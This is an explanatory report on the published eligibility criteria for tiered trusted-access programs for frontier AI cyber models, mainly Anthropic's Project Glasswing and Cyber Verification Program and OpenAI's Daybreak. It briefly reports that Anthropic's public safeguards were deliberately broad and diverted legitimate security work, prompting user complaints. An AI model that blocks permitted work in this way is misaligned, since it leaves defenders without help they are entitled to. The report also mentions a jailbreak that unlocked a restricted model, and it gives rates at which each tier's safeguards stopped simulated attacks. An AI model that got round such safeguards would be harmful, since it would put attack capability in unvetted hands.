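# Published eligibility criteria for tiered and trusted access to frontier AI models

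## What is trusted access, and what counts as a published criterion?

Under trusted access, the developer of an AI model gives vetted users capabilities that it withholds from the public. In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, built large trusted access programs for computer security. Both also have programs for the life sciences. Most programs divide access into tiers, each with its own permitted uses, entry requirements and safeguards. Safeguards are automatic checks that block or redirect risky requests.

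Axios reported in June 2026, in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to one restricted model. Because access is valuable to those who get it, it matters whether an outsider can tell who qualifies from what the developers publish.

### Why developers check the person as well as the prompt

Developers who filter user requests run into trouble with security work, because defenders and attackers often type the same thing. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone planning to repair the code or someone planning a break-in. Such work is called dual-use because its methods serve both protection and attack. A filter strict enough to stop the attacker also stops the defender, and OpenAI conceded that such restrictions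 had long hindered good-faith work.

The developer therefore looks for information that the prompt does not contain. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk depends on the user and the signals of trust around them, as well as on the model. A verified identity or a record of responsibly reporting software flaws suggests that a person is less likely to misuse the model, though it doesn't guarantee it, and gives the developer somebody to hold responsible. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) follows the same reasoning. The company's generally available models block most security work, and verified professionals can apply for versions that block less.

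One of the two ways developers grant the extra capability is to offer a separate model that the public cannot use. In April 2026, for example, OpenAI offered its highest tiers GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, a version of GPT‑5.4 that it had trained further to refuse less security work and to analyze compiled software without the source code.

The other way is to give users the same model with fewer safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten simulated multistage cyber operations, with five attempts at each. The ordinary safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, the safeguards stopped 46 attempts at some point and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, the next tier up, they stopped none, and the model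 completed 34.

The two methods of granting access can give customers very different capabilities, because some of the caution is built into the model, and turning off an outer filter doesn't remove it. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports completion rates for advanced requests, such as chaining several software flaws into one attack. The general model GPT‑5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0% in the tier that lifts those safeguards. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, the separate restricted model, completed 95.0%. OpenAI designed the test and filled it with the riskiest kinds of request, so the results are weak evidence about everyday defensive work, for which the company recommends the lower tier.

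Readers can't reliably tell from product names which method a developer has used. Claude Mythos 5.2 is open only to vetted users and Claude Fable 5.2 is broadly released, but Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes them as the same underlying model. Not every use of a restricted model requires admission, either. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) locates the worst risk in direct access, where a user can steer the model. The company's scanning product, Claude Security, runs Mythos in the background and returns only findings and suggested repairs. Eligibility rules therefore matter most where the user writes the prompts.

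### Where the idea comes from

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, described a middle course between publishing an AI model and keeping it secret. Users interact with the model, usually on the developer's servers, but never hold a copy that they could modify. He separated limits built into the software from "procedural" limits on who may use it and for what. For example, a developer that doesn't want its language model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data, or it could leave the model unchanged and vet the users. Trusted access relies heavily on vetting users. Shevlane expected tiers for different types of user. He also considered the objection that companies with a commercial interest would decide who may use what, with little accountability, and replied that governments or independent bodies could set the standards for those decisions.

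*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) applied the idea to computer security under the name "differential access", which means shaping access to give defenders an advantage over attackers. It argues that developers ask what harm a capability could do but seldom ask which defenders could safely use it, while attackers get similar tools by stealing models or using freely available ones. The paper sets out three approaches in order of increasing risk. Promote Access spreads low-risk tools widely, Manage Access adds controls such as know-your-customer checks (the identity checks banks use), and Deny by Default limits access to a select few. Defenders qualify by how securely they can use the capability and by how much others depend on them. A defender may meet one criterion but not the other. For example, a small water utility may be essential to the people it serves but have nobody on staff to run the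 tool.

### The main programs, 2025 to November 2026

- 2025: OpenAI began to put safeguards specific to cybersecurity into its released models. Later programs relax them for vetted users.
- 5 February 2026: OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC) as a pilot, with an invitation-only route for teams that needed more.
- April 2026: Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations Claude Mythos Preview to secure critical software.
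- About April 2026: Anthropic began its original Cyber Verification Program (CVP), with reduced safeguards on other Claude models.
- 14 April 2026: OpenAI added tiers to TAC and reserved GPT‑5.4‑Cyber for the highest.
- May 2026: OpenAI introduced Daybreak, the security initiative whose name its vetting scheme now carries, by the dating of The Hacker News (2026).
- 2 June 2026: Anthropic opened Glasswing, which had begun with about 50 participants, to 150 more, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).
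- 9 June 2026: Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and kept Mythos 5 for vetted partners, as Axios reported.
- 22 June 2026: OpenAI released the full GPT‑5.5‑Cyber to trusted defenders and started a program for security firms, the subject of Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).
- 10 August 2026: OpenAI introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue for general models and Daybreak Red for specialized ones, along with GPT‑5.6‑Cyber.
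- September 2026: Anthropic opened its Life Sciences Verification Program in beta, for biology and drug research.
- 6 October 2026: Anthropic merged Glasswing and the CVP into one program with three tiers.
- 8 October 2026: Anthropic (2026) announced the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, for defenders of the systems behind power, water and transport.
- 5 November 2026: OpenAI launched a further restricted model, described in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*.
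- By 25 November 2026: Anthropic was offering Claude Mythos 5.2 through both of its verification programs.

### The parts of an admission rule

A full admission rule answers five questions. A developer can publish some of the answers and withhold the rest. Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program*, as it stood on 2 December 2026, touches on all five questions.

The first part of the rule is who may apply. Anthropic lets individuals apply for Defense Access but keeps the two higher tiers for organizations. The second part is what evidence an applicant must provide, and in what form. For instance, a link to a public registry helps, while a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The third part is the conditions that apply after admission, which cover what the user may do with the model, how the user must secure accounts, and whether the developer keeps records of use.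 Some customers want zero data retention (ZDR), under which the developer keeps no copy of their prompts and responses. This is hard to reconcile with a program that relies on monitoring for misuse.

The fourth part is who decides, and how fast. Anthropic aims to answer within two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access. It sets no target for Specialized Access, the top tier, where the US government takes part in the review. The last part is what a refused applicant can do. At Anthropic, they can apply again after seven days.

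Leaving out any one of these changes how the rule works. If a developer invites "security professionals" without saying what evidence it accepts, a freelancer can't know whether a portfolio counts. Without a deadline, a developer can refuse people by never answering them. Someone other than the developer may also make the final decision on access. According to the announcements listed on Anthropic's Mythos page, Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time, and the company restored it to a set of US organizations after the government approved, so a customer could have met every published condition and still lost access.

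### Criteria, factors and forms

An eligibility criterion, in the strict sense, is a stated condition that applicants can check for themselves before they apply. For example, if a developer required firms to have held a business registration for at least two years, a firm could look at its certificate to see whether it met this condition.

A factor is something the developer says it weighs, without saying what would be enough. An invented example is "We consider your standing in the security community." A ten-person firm with one well-known researcher cannot tell from this whether it would qualify.

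An instruction to complete a form is less informative than either. "Tell us about your team and how you would use the model" lets applicants know what to send, but not which answers will get them access. A long form can be mistaken for a detailed rule.

Actual eligibility pages mix criteria with less specific statements. On its Daybreak help page, OpenAI sets a minimum age of 18 for individuals, which is a criterion. It also lists factors, including "risk considerations" and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem, without specifying a required level for any of them. In its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI refers to "governance and safety indicators" in much the same way. On the form *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, it asks what an organization protects and warns that submitting the form guarantees neither eligibility nor access to a model.

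Even a proper criterion may be necessary for admission without being sufficient. Anthropic tells applicants for Red Team Access that fitting one of its described profiles does not guarantee approval. OpenAI says that approval is not automatic and that a purchase alone won't secure it. Applicants who meet every criterion are still subject to the developer's discretion, meaning its freedom to admit, refuse or remove them whatever the published text says. Some discretion is probably unavoidable, since a patient attacker can assemble the right paperwork too. Programs vary a lot in how much of the decision they leave to discretion.

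### Four tests

A rule is public if a stranger can read it before applying, without a contract or a personal contact at the company. OpenAI committed to something close to this standard in April 2026, when it promised "clear, objective criteria" for access to advanced capabilities. But a published text can still be unclear. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) called that same announcement "difficult to follow".

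A published criterion should be stable. Developers will change their rules as models improve, but a changed rule still meets this test if the developer dates the change and gives people time to adapt. In October 2026, Anthropic told Defense Access users that stricter login requirements would apply from 15 December, which gave them about two months to adapt. Review targets changed too. The 24 October copy of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gave one target of seven business days for applications, but by 2 December the target had shortened to two days for Defense Access and lengthened to two weeks for Red Team Access.

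One test is whether the developer applies the rule consistently, so that similar applicants get similar answers. Published text can't settle this. It requires comparing outcomes for similar applicants, and the public mostly hears about admissions because rejected firms have little reason to publicize their rejection. Evidence on this test will therefore be thinner than on the other three, and a lack of known complaints is only weak evidence of consistency.

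Can a refused applicant find out why and have the decision reviewed? In a full review, someone other than the first reviewer reexamines the original decision. The right to reapply is weaker, and an applicant who doesn't know which document fell short can only guess what to change.

A program can do well on one test and badly on another. To apply to OpenAI's life-science program, an institution must have a service agreement with the company and request the application from its account representative. The program therefore comes close to failing the first test, even if OpenAI has never changed the rule and treats every institution alike. A developer that published only the sentence "we admit whom we choose" could pass the first two tests indefinitely, but nobody could use that sentence to check whether it passed the third.

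The tests can also conflict. In late October Anthropic asked applicants for details of their organization, a description of their work and an attestation about security controls. Five weeks later the page also listed certificates, accreditations and test reports, sorted by type of applicant. The change made the rule easier to check in advance, but a testing firm that had prepared from the October version might have had to start again.

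## How were the members of Project Glasswing chosen?

Anthropic picked the organizations that got Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Its announcements explained the choices in general terms but contained no rule that an organization could have used beforehand to check whether it qualified. From June, the US government also affected who could use the newest Mythos model.

### The first group

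On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Over 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software got access, but the announcement didn't name them. Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so Anthropic had chosen those partners before the program was public.

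Because Mythos Preview was so capable of finding security flaws, Anthropic wanted to give it to organizations whose systems make up a large share of what attackers can target. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Repairing a flaw in a widely used system protects many organizations at once. A repair to the Linux kernel, for example, protects most of the world's servers rather than a single company.

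Membership also had financial value. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) and $125 per million output tokens. Three of the eleven partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, run cloud platforms through which participants could use the model. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so they gained a tool that many of their competitors presumably lacked. These firms also maintain software that enormous numbers of people rely on, so the benefits they received don't show that Anthropic favored its business partners. But without a published threshold, an outsider can't tell how much each consideration counted.

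### The June expansion

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries. Most of them also provide critical infrastructure to many other countries. The company said the new group covered industries the first group had largely missed, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many of the new members were vendors, meaning companies or nonprofits whose code many other organizations use.

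According to Anthropic, a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

These reasons are close to the two tests *Asymmetry by Design* had proposed a year earlier, which were how much others depend on a defender and how securely the defender can use the tool. They seem a sensible way to decide where to start.

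The announcement is of little use to an organization that wants to know whether it qualifies. The figure of 100 million people comes closest to a threshold, but it is Anthropic's own estimate, made by a method the announcement doesn't explain. The announcement also applies the figure only to "most" members, which implies that some fall below it. A company that makes control software for 300 water utilities, for example, could count everyone those utilities serve or only the people who would lose water in a realistic attack, and the two totals might differ enormously. Even a company that was sure of passing 100 million would have no promise of a place, so the figure is a factor Anthropic weighed and not a criterion. The security requirements could have worked as criteria, because a firm can check its own controls, but the announcement didn't list them.

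### What an outsider could find out

The launch announcement gave only maintainers of open-source software a way to apply, through a separate program called Claude for Open Source. Anthropic also promised the Cyber Verification Program (CVP) in the announcement, but it didn't give access to Mythos at first. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, a shorter program page, describes the partners and prices but not how to apply. In June, the company offered trusted security teams some of the tools it had built for Glasswing partners, on request, but that announcement also had no application form for Glasswing itself.

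The announcements did not include a full list of members either. Anthropic declined to name the organizations it added in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Verizon announced its own membership and claimed to be the only telecommunications provider taking part, according to Converge Digest's *Verizon Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing to Test AI Cybersecurity* (2026), dated 15 May. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Brings Its Most Powerful Mythos AI Model to India* identifies Cloudflare as an original partner and cites a Financial Times report that the June group included Samsung, SK Telecom, SK Hynix, Okta, the payment-messaging network Swift, the settlement platform Euroclear, the owner of the New York Stock Exchange, NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

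Security may be a good reason to keep the list private. An organization that has just started scanning with Mythos may have many unrepaired flaws, and attackers would like to know which organizations those are. But without the list, outsiders can't compare the members with similar organizations that didn't get in.

The April and June announcements list no grounds for turning an organization down, set no deadline for an answer and provide no way to request a review of a refusal.

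### Those left out, and the case for speed

Because there was no general application form, organizations approached Anthropic privately. Axios described security vendors, researchers and infrastructure operators "scrambling for access" to the new models. This is good evidence of demand but weaker evidence of unfairness, since the article doesn't identify an organization that asked for access and lost out to a less deserving one. Still, private lobbying tends to favor organizations that already have contacts at the company. A large bank is more likely to have one than a volunteer-run software project, although the open-source route may have helped some of those projects.

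On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards, giving outsiders a partial substitute. Anthropic's head of product management for research told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative, so the safeguards might also divert some legitimate security work to an older model. Three days later, Anthropic acknowledged many users' complaints that the safeguards were too broad.

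Governments outside the first few countries also had reason to want access. The June expansion reached institutions in more than 15 countries, which left out most of the world. Anthropic said only that it intended to extend the project's reach much further.

Anthropic gave several reasons for starting quickly with a small group. In April it warned that capabilities like those of Mythos Preview would soon spread, possibly to people who wouldn't use them safely. In June it said it expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. In August it said that starting early with a few organizations gave defenders "a window of time" to fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

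Anthropic couldn't open the model to everyone either. It said in June that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release. It also said that checking flaws, reporting them and distributing repairs now took longer than finding them. Adding members might therefore only have lengthened the queue of flaws waiting to be fixed. Yet Anthropic estimated in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, far more than the program's roughly 200 members.

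The argument from urgency is fairly convincing for the April selection, because reading applications takes time and the first partners maintained software that almost any reasonable selection would have covered. It is less convincing as a reason for publishing so little afterwards, since Anthropic could have described its security requirements or its method for estimating harm without admitting anyone sooner. Anthropic did not open applications for Mythos-class access to security teams in general until October, six months after the launch.

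Axios also pointed to a commercial motive. Selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from dangerous capabilities while keeping them away from most people, and both companies were considering stock market listings at the time. This motive is compatible with a sincere concern for security, and readers can't separate the two using the published reasons.

Help Net Security reported that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* adds that the data came from a survey of a limited number of partners, and that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. These totals don't establish whether a different 200 organizations would have made better use of the access.

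### The US government's part

At the launch, Anthropic said it had been discussing Mythos Preview's capabilities with US officials. It said the June expansion followed several weeks of close collaboration with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. Anthropic didn't say whether officials suggested members, objected to any, or only gave general advice.

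The government's influence became much more visible ten days later, just after Anthropic had offered Glasswing members an upgrade from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5. On 12 June, the government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order was an export control, a legal limit on supplying sensitive technology to foreigners. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* explains that Anthropic had no way of checking its users' nationality. The company therefore turned both models off for everyone.

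The two sides' reasons are hard to compare because the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a method of getting around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and it exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

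RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm, gives a more serious account, in which the order reportedly followed a report from Amazon to the Trump administration about a jailbreak that unlocked Mythos 5 and threatened national security. The difference between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 matters less here than it might seem, since Anthropic has described Fable 5 as a way to release the Mythos model broadly with dual-use security work blocked. If RANE's account of Amazon's role is right, information from one of Glasswing's launch partners led to an order that deprived the other members of their upgrade.

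Techzine, citing Bloomberg, reported that some Glasswing participants could still use the older Mythos Preview during the suspension.

Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 in two steps. On 26 June, it announced that the government would let it restore the model to "a set of US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure", in a statement quoted by DW. Anthropic didn't say how many, but Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* cites a Semafor report of more than 100 institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written to Anthropic that its work with the government had yielded "significant progress", according to Fortune (2026).

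For those few days, an organization's nationality mattered more than that of its employees. The Decoder's *Anthropic gets US approval to bring back Claude Mythos 5* reports that foreign staff at the approved organizations could use Mythos 5. But foreign members of Glasswing, which included Samsung if the Financial Times list is right, presumably had to wait, even if many people depended on their code.

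On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls on both models, and said it would begin restoring access the next day (notice reproduced in Willison, 2026). Around the same time, Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks (Fortune, 2026).

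In August, Anthropic said it was still working with the US government to add Glasswing members, focusing on organizations that protected critical infrastructure and met strict security requirements. Since October, the company and the government have jointly reviewed every new applicant for Specialized Access, the highest CVP tier.

### Which decisions had public criteria?

| Decision in 2026 | What the public could read | Who answers for it |
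|---|---|---|
| First members, April | A broad description of critical software, published with the choices | Anthropic |
| About 150 more members, June | Sectors, an estimate of harm and a mention of security requirements | Anthropic, with an unclear contribution from the government |
| Suspension of Mythos 5, 12 June | The scope of the order, but no detailed reason | The US government for the order; Anthropic for turning the models off for everyone |
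| Return to some US organizations, 26 June | A one-line description of the group | The government for the approval; it is unclear who drew up the list |
| New Specialized Access members, from October | Some conditions and required security controls | Anthropic and the government jointly |

Only the October reviews have conditions that an applicant can check in any detail, but the help page doesn't name the government agency involved or explain what the agency looks for.

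Anthropic objected to the June order partly because of the process behind it. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done under a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Much of that complaint could also apply to Anthropic's own selection of Glasswing members. But the government's decision called for a fuller explanation, because it took a product away from people who were already using it, while Anthropic was offering a new product that nobody was entitled to.

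The Commerce Department answers to the president and Congress, while Anthropic answers mainly to its owners and customers, and an organization it passed over may be neither. Joint review could make this worse for applicants, because the company and the government could each blame the other for a refusal. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be the right organization to run large security projects like this one. Such a body could publish its reasons and hear complaints, but Anthropic described this as a medium-term possibility and didn't commit to handing over decisions about membership.

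### The transfer in October

On 6 October, Anthropic combined Glasswing with the CVP. Existing Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access and didn't need new approval for current models. They could also keep using their earlier models under their existing terms, according to the October copy of Anthropic's help page.

Anthropic selected many Glasswing members largely because an attack on their code could do great harm. But by 2 December, it was telling new applicants that operating critical infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify them for Specialized Access. They must show that they are authorized to test systems such as power grids or interbank transfer networks, and describe work that they can't do in the tier below. Some Glasswing members would probably meet these requirements, since Anthropic had expected from the start that the program would include penetration testing, in which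 defenders simulate an attack. Others may mostly scan their own code, which would usually place a new applicant in the lowest tier.

It is also unclear whether the exemption let members use later models without new approval. The October page listed Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 as covered by the move, but didn't specify whether members would need approval for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic was offering by 25 November. By 2 December, the help page no longer included the sentence exempting Glasswing members.

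## What must cyber defenders show to get access from Anthropic?

Since 6 October 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program (CVP) has been the main way for security teams to get Claude models with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic's notice that day briefly described the three tiers and left the entry conditions to other pages. By 2 December, Anthropic's help page for the program had grown into a detailed set of rules.

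Many teams don't need to apply, because Anthropic's generally available models already review code, repair known flaws and sort security alerts. A team needs the CVP when the ordinary safeguards block its work, such as confirming that an attacker could exploit a flaw. On 2 December, the tiers differed as follows:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, detecting attacks, ranking and confirming flaws | Authorized penetration testing, simulated attacks, development of exploits and other offensive tools | Authorized testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe attack techniques |
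| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals on any paid plan | Organizations on Enterprise or API plans | Organizations on Enterprise or API plans |
| Approved users | No default limit for organizations; an individual's access covers one person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security controls | Multi-factor login; API keys replaced at least every seven days; stricter rules from 15 December | Login that resists phishing; new API keys at least once a week; accounts on the company's own domain; devices that the organization controls; controls on outbound network traffic; background checks | All the Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
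| Evidence | Proof of identity or business details, and a description of the security work | The same, plus documents that depend on the type of applicant | The same basic details, plus authority to test such systems and an account of work that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
| Target for an answer | Two days | Two weeks, with longer waits because of high demand | None |

All three tiers cover the same models, including Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, but they differ in how much the safeguards block. Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and attacks that knock a service offline.

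### How much each tier unlocks

Anthropic tested the tiers on CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated attacks made by the AI security company Irregular. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, tests of single tasks don't show whether a model can follow a branching operation or recover from its own errors. Irregular therefore built its scenarios from attack trees, which map the steps of an attack and the prerequisites for each. A full offensive operation can take a human expert weeks or months, according to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*.

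Help Net Security reported that on these ten simulated operations, the safeguards blocked 46 of 50 attempts under Defense Access and none under Red Team Access. Claude Opus 5.5's success rate rose from 8% to 68% between the two tiers, so admission to Red Team Access is the decision with the most at stake in this test. Anthropic could mistakenly give an attacker a model that can complete about two-thirds of these simulated operations, or turn away a genuine testing firm and leave it with a model that stops partway through most of the work its clients pay for.

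ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) adds that the model succeeded 67.6% of the time with no safeguards, a result the article treats as representing Specialized Access. This is practically the same as the Red Team result, so the extra freedom in the top tier must matter mainly for work that these scenarios didn't include. Red Team users still face real-time blocks on actions that could cause physical harm or widespread disruption, such as deploying ransomware.

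These numbers come from Anthropic's test of its own safeguards. ENTER.CO's *Claude ciberseguridad* notes this and warns that the results are neither an independent audit nor a success rate for attacks on real systems. Outsiders would have trouble repeating the test because Irregular's evaluations are proprietary, according to its *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*. The test also used only ten scenarios. The four successes under Defense Access could all have come from one scenario with an unusual gap in its safeguards or, more worryingly, from four different scenarios.

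The difference between 46 blocked attempts and none is still too large to attribute to chance. The test can't measure how well Defense Access works for defenders, because the scenarios are attacks, which the tier is supposed to block. Anthropic warns approved users that the safeguards may still interrupt work their tier allows.

### Identity and security controls

Defense Access requires the least evidence. An organization gives its legal name, address and business registration number. An individual shows a physical government-issued photo ID, not a photocopy, and may have to take a live selfie. Both describe their security work and how they will use Claude.

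NexPanama's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*, a Spanish version of part of the October announcement, describes the tier as covering security teams at companies, nonprofits, universities and government bodies, as well as infrastructure operators of any size, such as regional hospitals and municipal utilities. A small water utility that had little chance of an invitation to Glasswing can therefore apply for this tier with its registration details and a few security controls.

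The controls protect against someone stealing a vetted user's access. An API key lets a program use the model, so anyone who copies the key can use the model too. Replacing API keys every seven days limits how long a stolen one works. Multi-factor login requires proof of identity beyond a password, but a fake login page can trick a user into handing over some kinds of proof, such as a texted code. Hardware security keys resist this trick, which is why Google Cloud recommends them for administrators' accounts.

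From 15 December, Defense Access requires phishing-resistant login and no longer allows long-lived API keys. Anthropic recommends that customers move to Workload Identity Federation. This replaces permanent keys with short-lived credentials, according to Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026).

Most of these controls are criteria in the strict sense, because an organization can check whether it has them. A few are less clear. "Outbound network controls" could mean anything from a basic firewall to a short list of permitted destinations, and "background checks" could mean a criminal record search or only a call to a former employer. In October, Anthropic referred applicants to a separate help article for details of each tier's requirements.

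The December page is also inconsistent about API keys in the two higher tiers. In the application instructions, Anthropic asks organizations to replace their keys at least every seven days. But in the setup instructions for Claude Console, where API customers manage their accounts, it requires Red Team and Specialized users to turn keys off. Both rules could apply if the first covers the organization in general and the second covers only the part of the account with CVP access, but the page doesn't say whether that is the case.

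According to press reports in October, applicants had to prove that they had the controls. By December, Anthropic was asking for an attestation, a formal statement that the controls are in place. In Claude Console, Anthropic also checks some controls automatically, and CVP access stays inactive until the settings meet the requirements. It can't automatically check whether a firm has run background checks on its staff, so at least part of the attestation depends on the applicant's honesty or on documents that Anthropic might request later.

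Applicants describe their security work on a form, but Anthropic doesn't state what would be enough. This matters most to individuals. In October, CNA reported that Defense Access was open to researchers with a record of reported vulnerabilities. The December page lists individual researchers and bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, but doesn't mention a record. A student who has never reported a flaw can't tell whether to expect approval.

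### The evidence for Red Team Access

For Red Team Access, Anthropic also asks for documents, and these depend on which of four kinds of applicant is applying.

An in-house red team attacks its own employer's systems to find weaknesses before someone else does. It must supply all of the following:

- Proof that the employer has a security program. Anthropic accepts the cybersecurity section of the latest annual report, a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate (which an outside auditor grants under an international standard for managing information security), or a SOC 2 Type II report (an outside auditor's account of whether security controls worked over a period of months). It also accepts a paid bug bounty program that has run for at least 12 months, and infrastructure operators can use a security obligation that applies to their sector.
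- The testing team's name, its lead and its approximate headcount.
- Confirmation that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.
- One sign of skill. This can be team members with offensive security certifications, public work such as research or conference talks, or an internal test report with the sensitive parts removed.

Critical infrastructure operators must also show that they are listed in a sector registry. Anthropic's examples of certifications are OSCP and GPEN, which are exam-based penetration testing qualifications from two training organizations, and CREST Registered Tester, an individual qualification from CREST, a nonprofit that accredits security testing.

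A government red team needs the same things except the proof of a security program. Anthropic doesn't say which countries' governments may apply.

An established testing firm needs only one credential in its own name. It can be a CVE Numbering Authority, which is authorized to assign entries in CVE, the public catalog of known software flaws. It can also be a full member of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association of teams that respond to attacks. A testing accreditation also qualifies, such as CREST's for companies, the British government's CHECK scheme for firms that test public-sector systems, or FedRAMP 3PAO status, which lets a firm assess cloud services for the US government. So does a recent CVE credit, which is a catalog entry that names the firm as the finder of a flaw.

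Some of these credentials are much harder to get than others. Accreditation usually involves an outside body examining the firm. A CVE credit might reflect months of excellent research or one minor flaw in a program that hardly anyone uses. The credit is probably the weakest sign of trustworthiness on the list, since a capable attacker could earn one too. But it's also the easiest for a small firm to get if it does good technical work and can't pay for accreditation. Anthropic doesn't say how old a "recent" credit can be.

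A smaller testing firm without any of these credentials can still match a row, but it must supply four things:

- A business registration at least one year old.
- A public description of the testing it offers.
- Offensive security certifications held by two or more of its testers.
- One document from the past 12 months that shows its work for clients. This can be a statement of work or a test report, with confidential details removed, or a reference from a client.

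### A worked application

A hypothetical testing firm registered 14 months ago. Its website describes its penetration testing services, two of its testers hold the OSCP, and a client wrote it a reference five months ago. It has an Enterprise plan and all the required security controls, but no accreditation and no CVE credit.

The firm meets the criteria in the smaller-firm row. Its registration is two months older than the minimum, it has exactly the required number of certified testers, and its client reference falls within the last 12 months. Its own website counts as evidence for the service pages, though Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently for most other items. The firm could check all this in an afternoon before applying.

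If one of the two testers leaves, the firm no longer matches the row, even if the remaining tester is excellent and nothing else changes. It could hire or train another certified tester. It could also look for a flaw in widely used software, report it, and ask for the catalog entry to credit the firm by name. With that credit, it would match the row for established firms, which has no minimum age or number of certified staff. Under these rules, a two-month-old firm with one recent credit is in a better position than a ten-year-old firm with one certified tester and no credit.

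The rules are hardest on people who work alone. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, and a self-employed tester can't qualify for the Red Team tier by employing two certified testers. Even with a strong personal record, the tester can't get into that tier unless their business has its own credential. One reasonable argument for this is that several of the controls, such as company-managed devices and outbound network controls, are designed for organizations that supervise their staff. But bug bounty hunters do much of their work alone, and they often prove that a flaw is serious by developing an exploit, which falls under the Red Team tier.

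The criteria also fit university research groups poorly. Universities can verify as organizations, and Anthropic recommends Red Team Access for "offensive security researchers" in its guidance on how customers should divide access among their staff. But none of the four rows covers a group that studies attacks without testing its employer's systems or selling tests to clients. The in-house row is probably the closest, but it would require the group to document the university's security program as well as its own work.

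Even the firm with two certified testers could be refused, because matching a row "doesn't guarantee approval". Anthropic might doubt the client reference or find the description of the firm's work too vague, and it doesn't publish a list of grounds for refusing an applicant whose documents are in order. In October, Anthropic said it weighed factors such as the legal environment an organization operates in and whether the organization mainly serves military or intelligence customers. The December page no longer lists these factors, so it's unclear whether having a large military client would still affect a firm's application.

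Approval wouldn't let the firm use Claude on its clients' systems either. Each tier covers only independent bug hunting and work on an organization's own systems, so a firm needs separate approval to test for clients.

### Specialized Access

The top tier's two main conditions, besides the security controls, are authority to test systemically important infrastructure and a need that Red Team Access doesn't meet.

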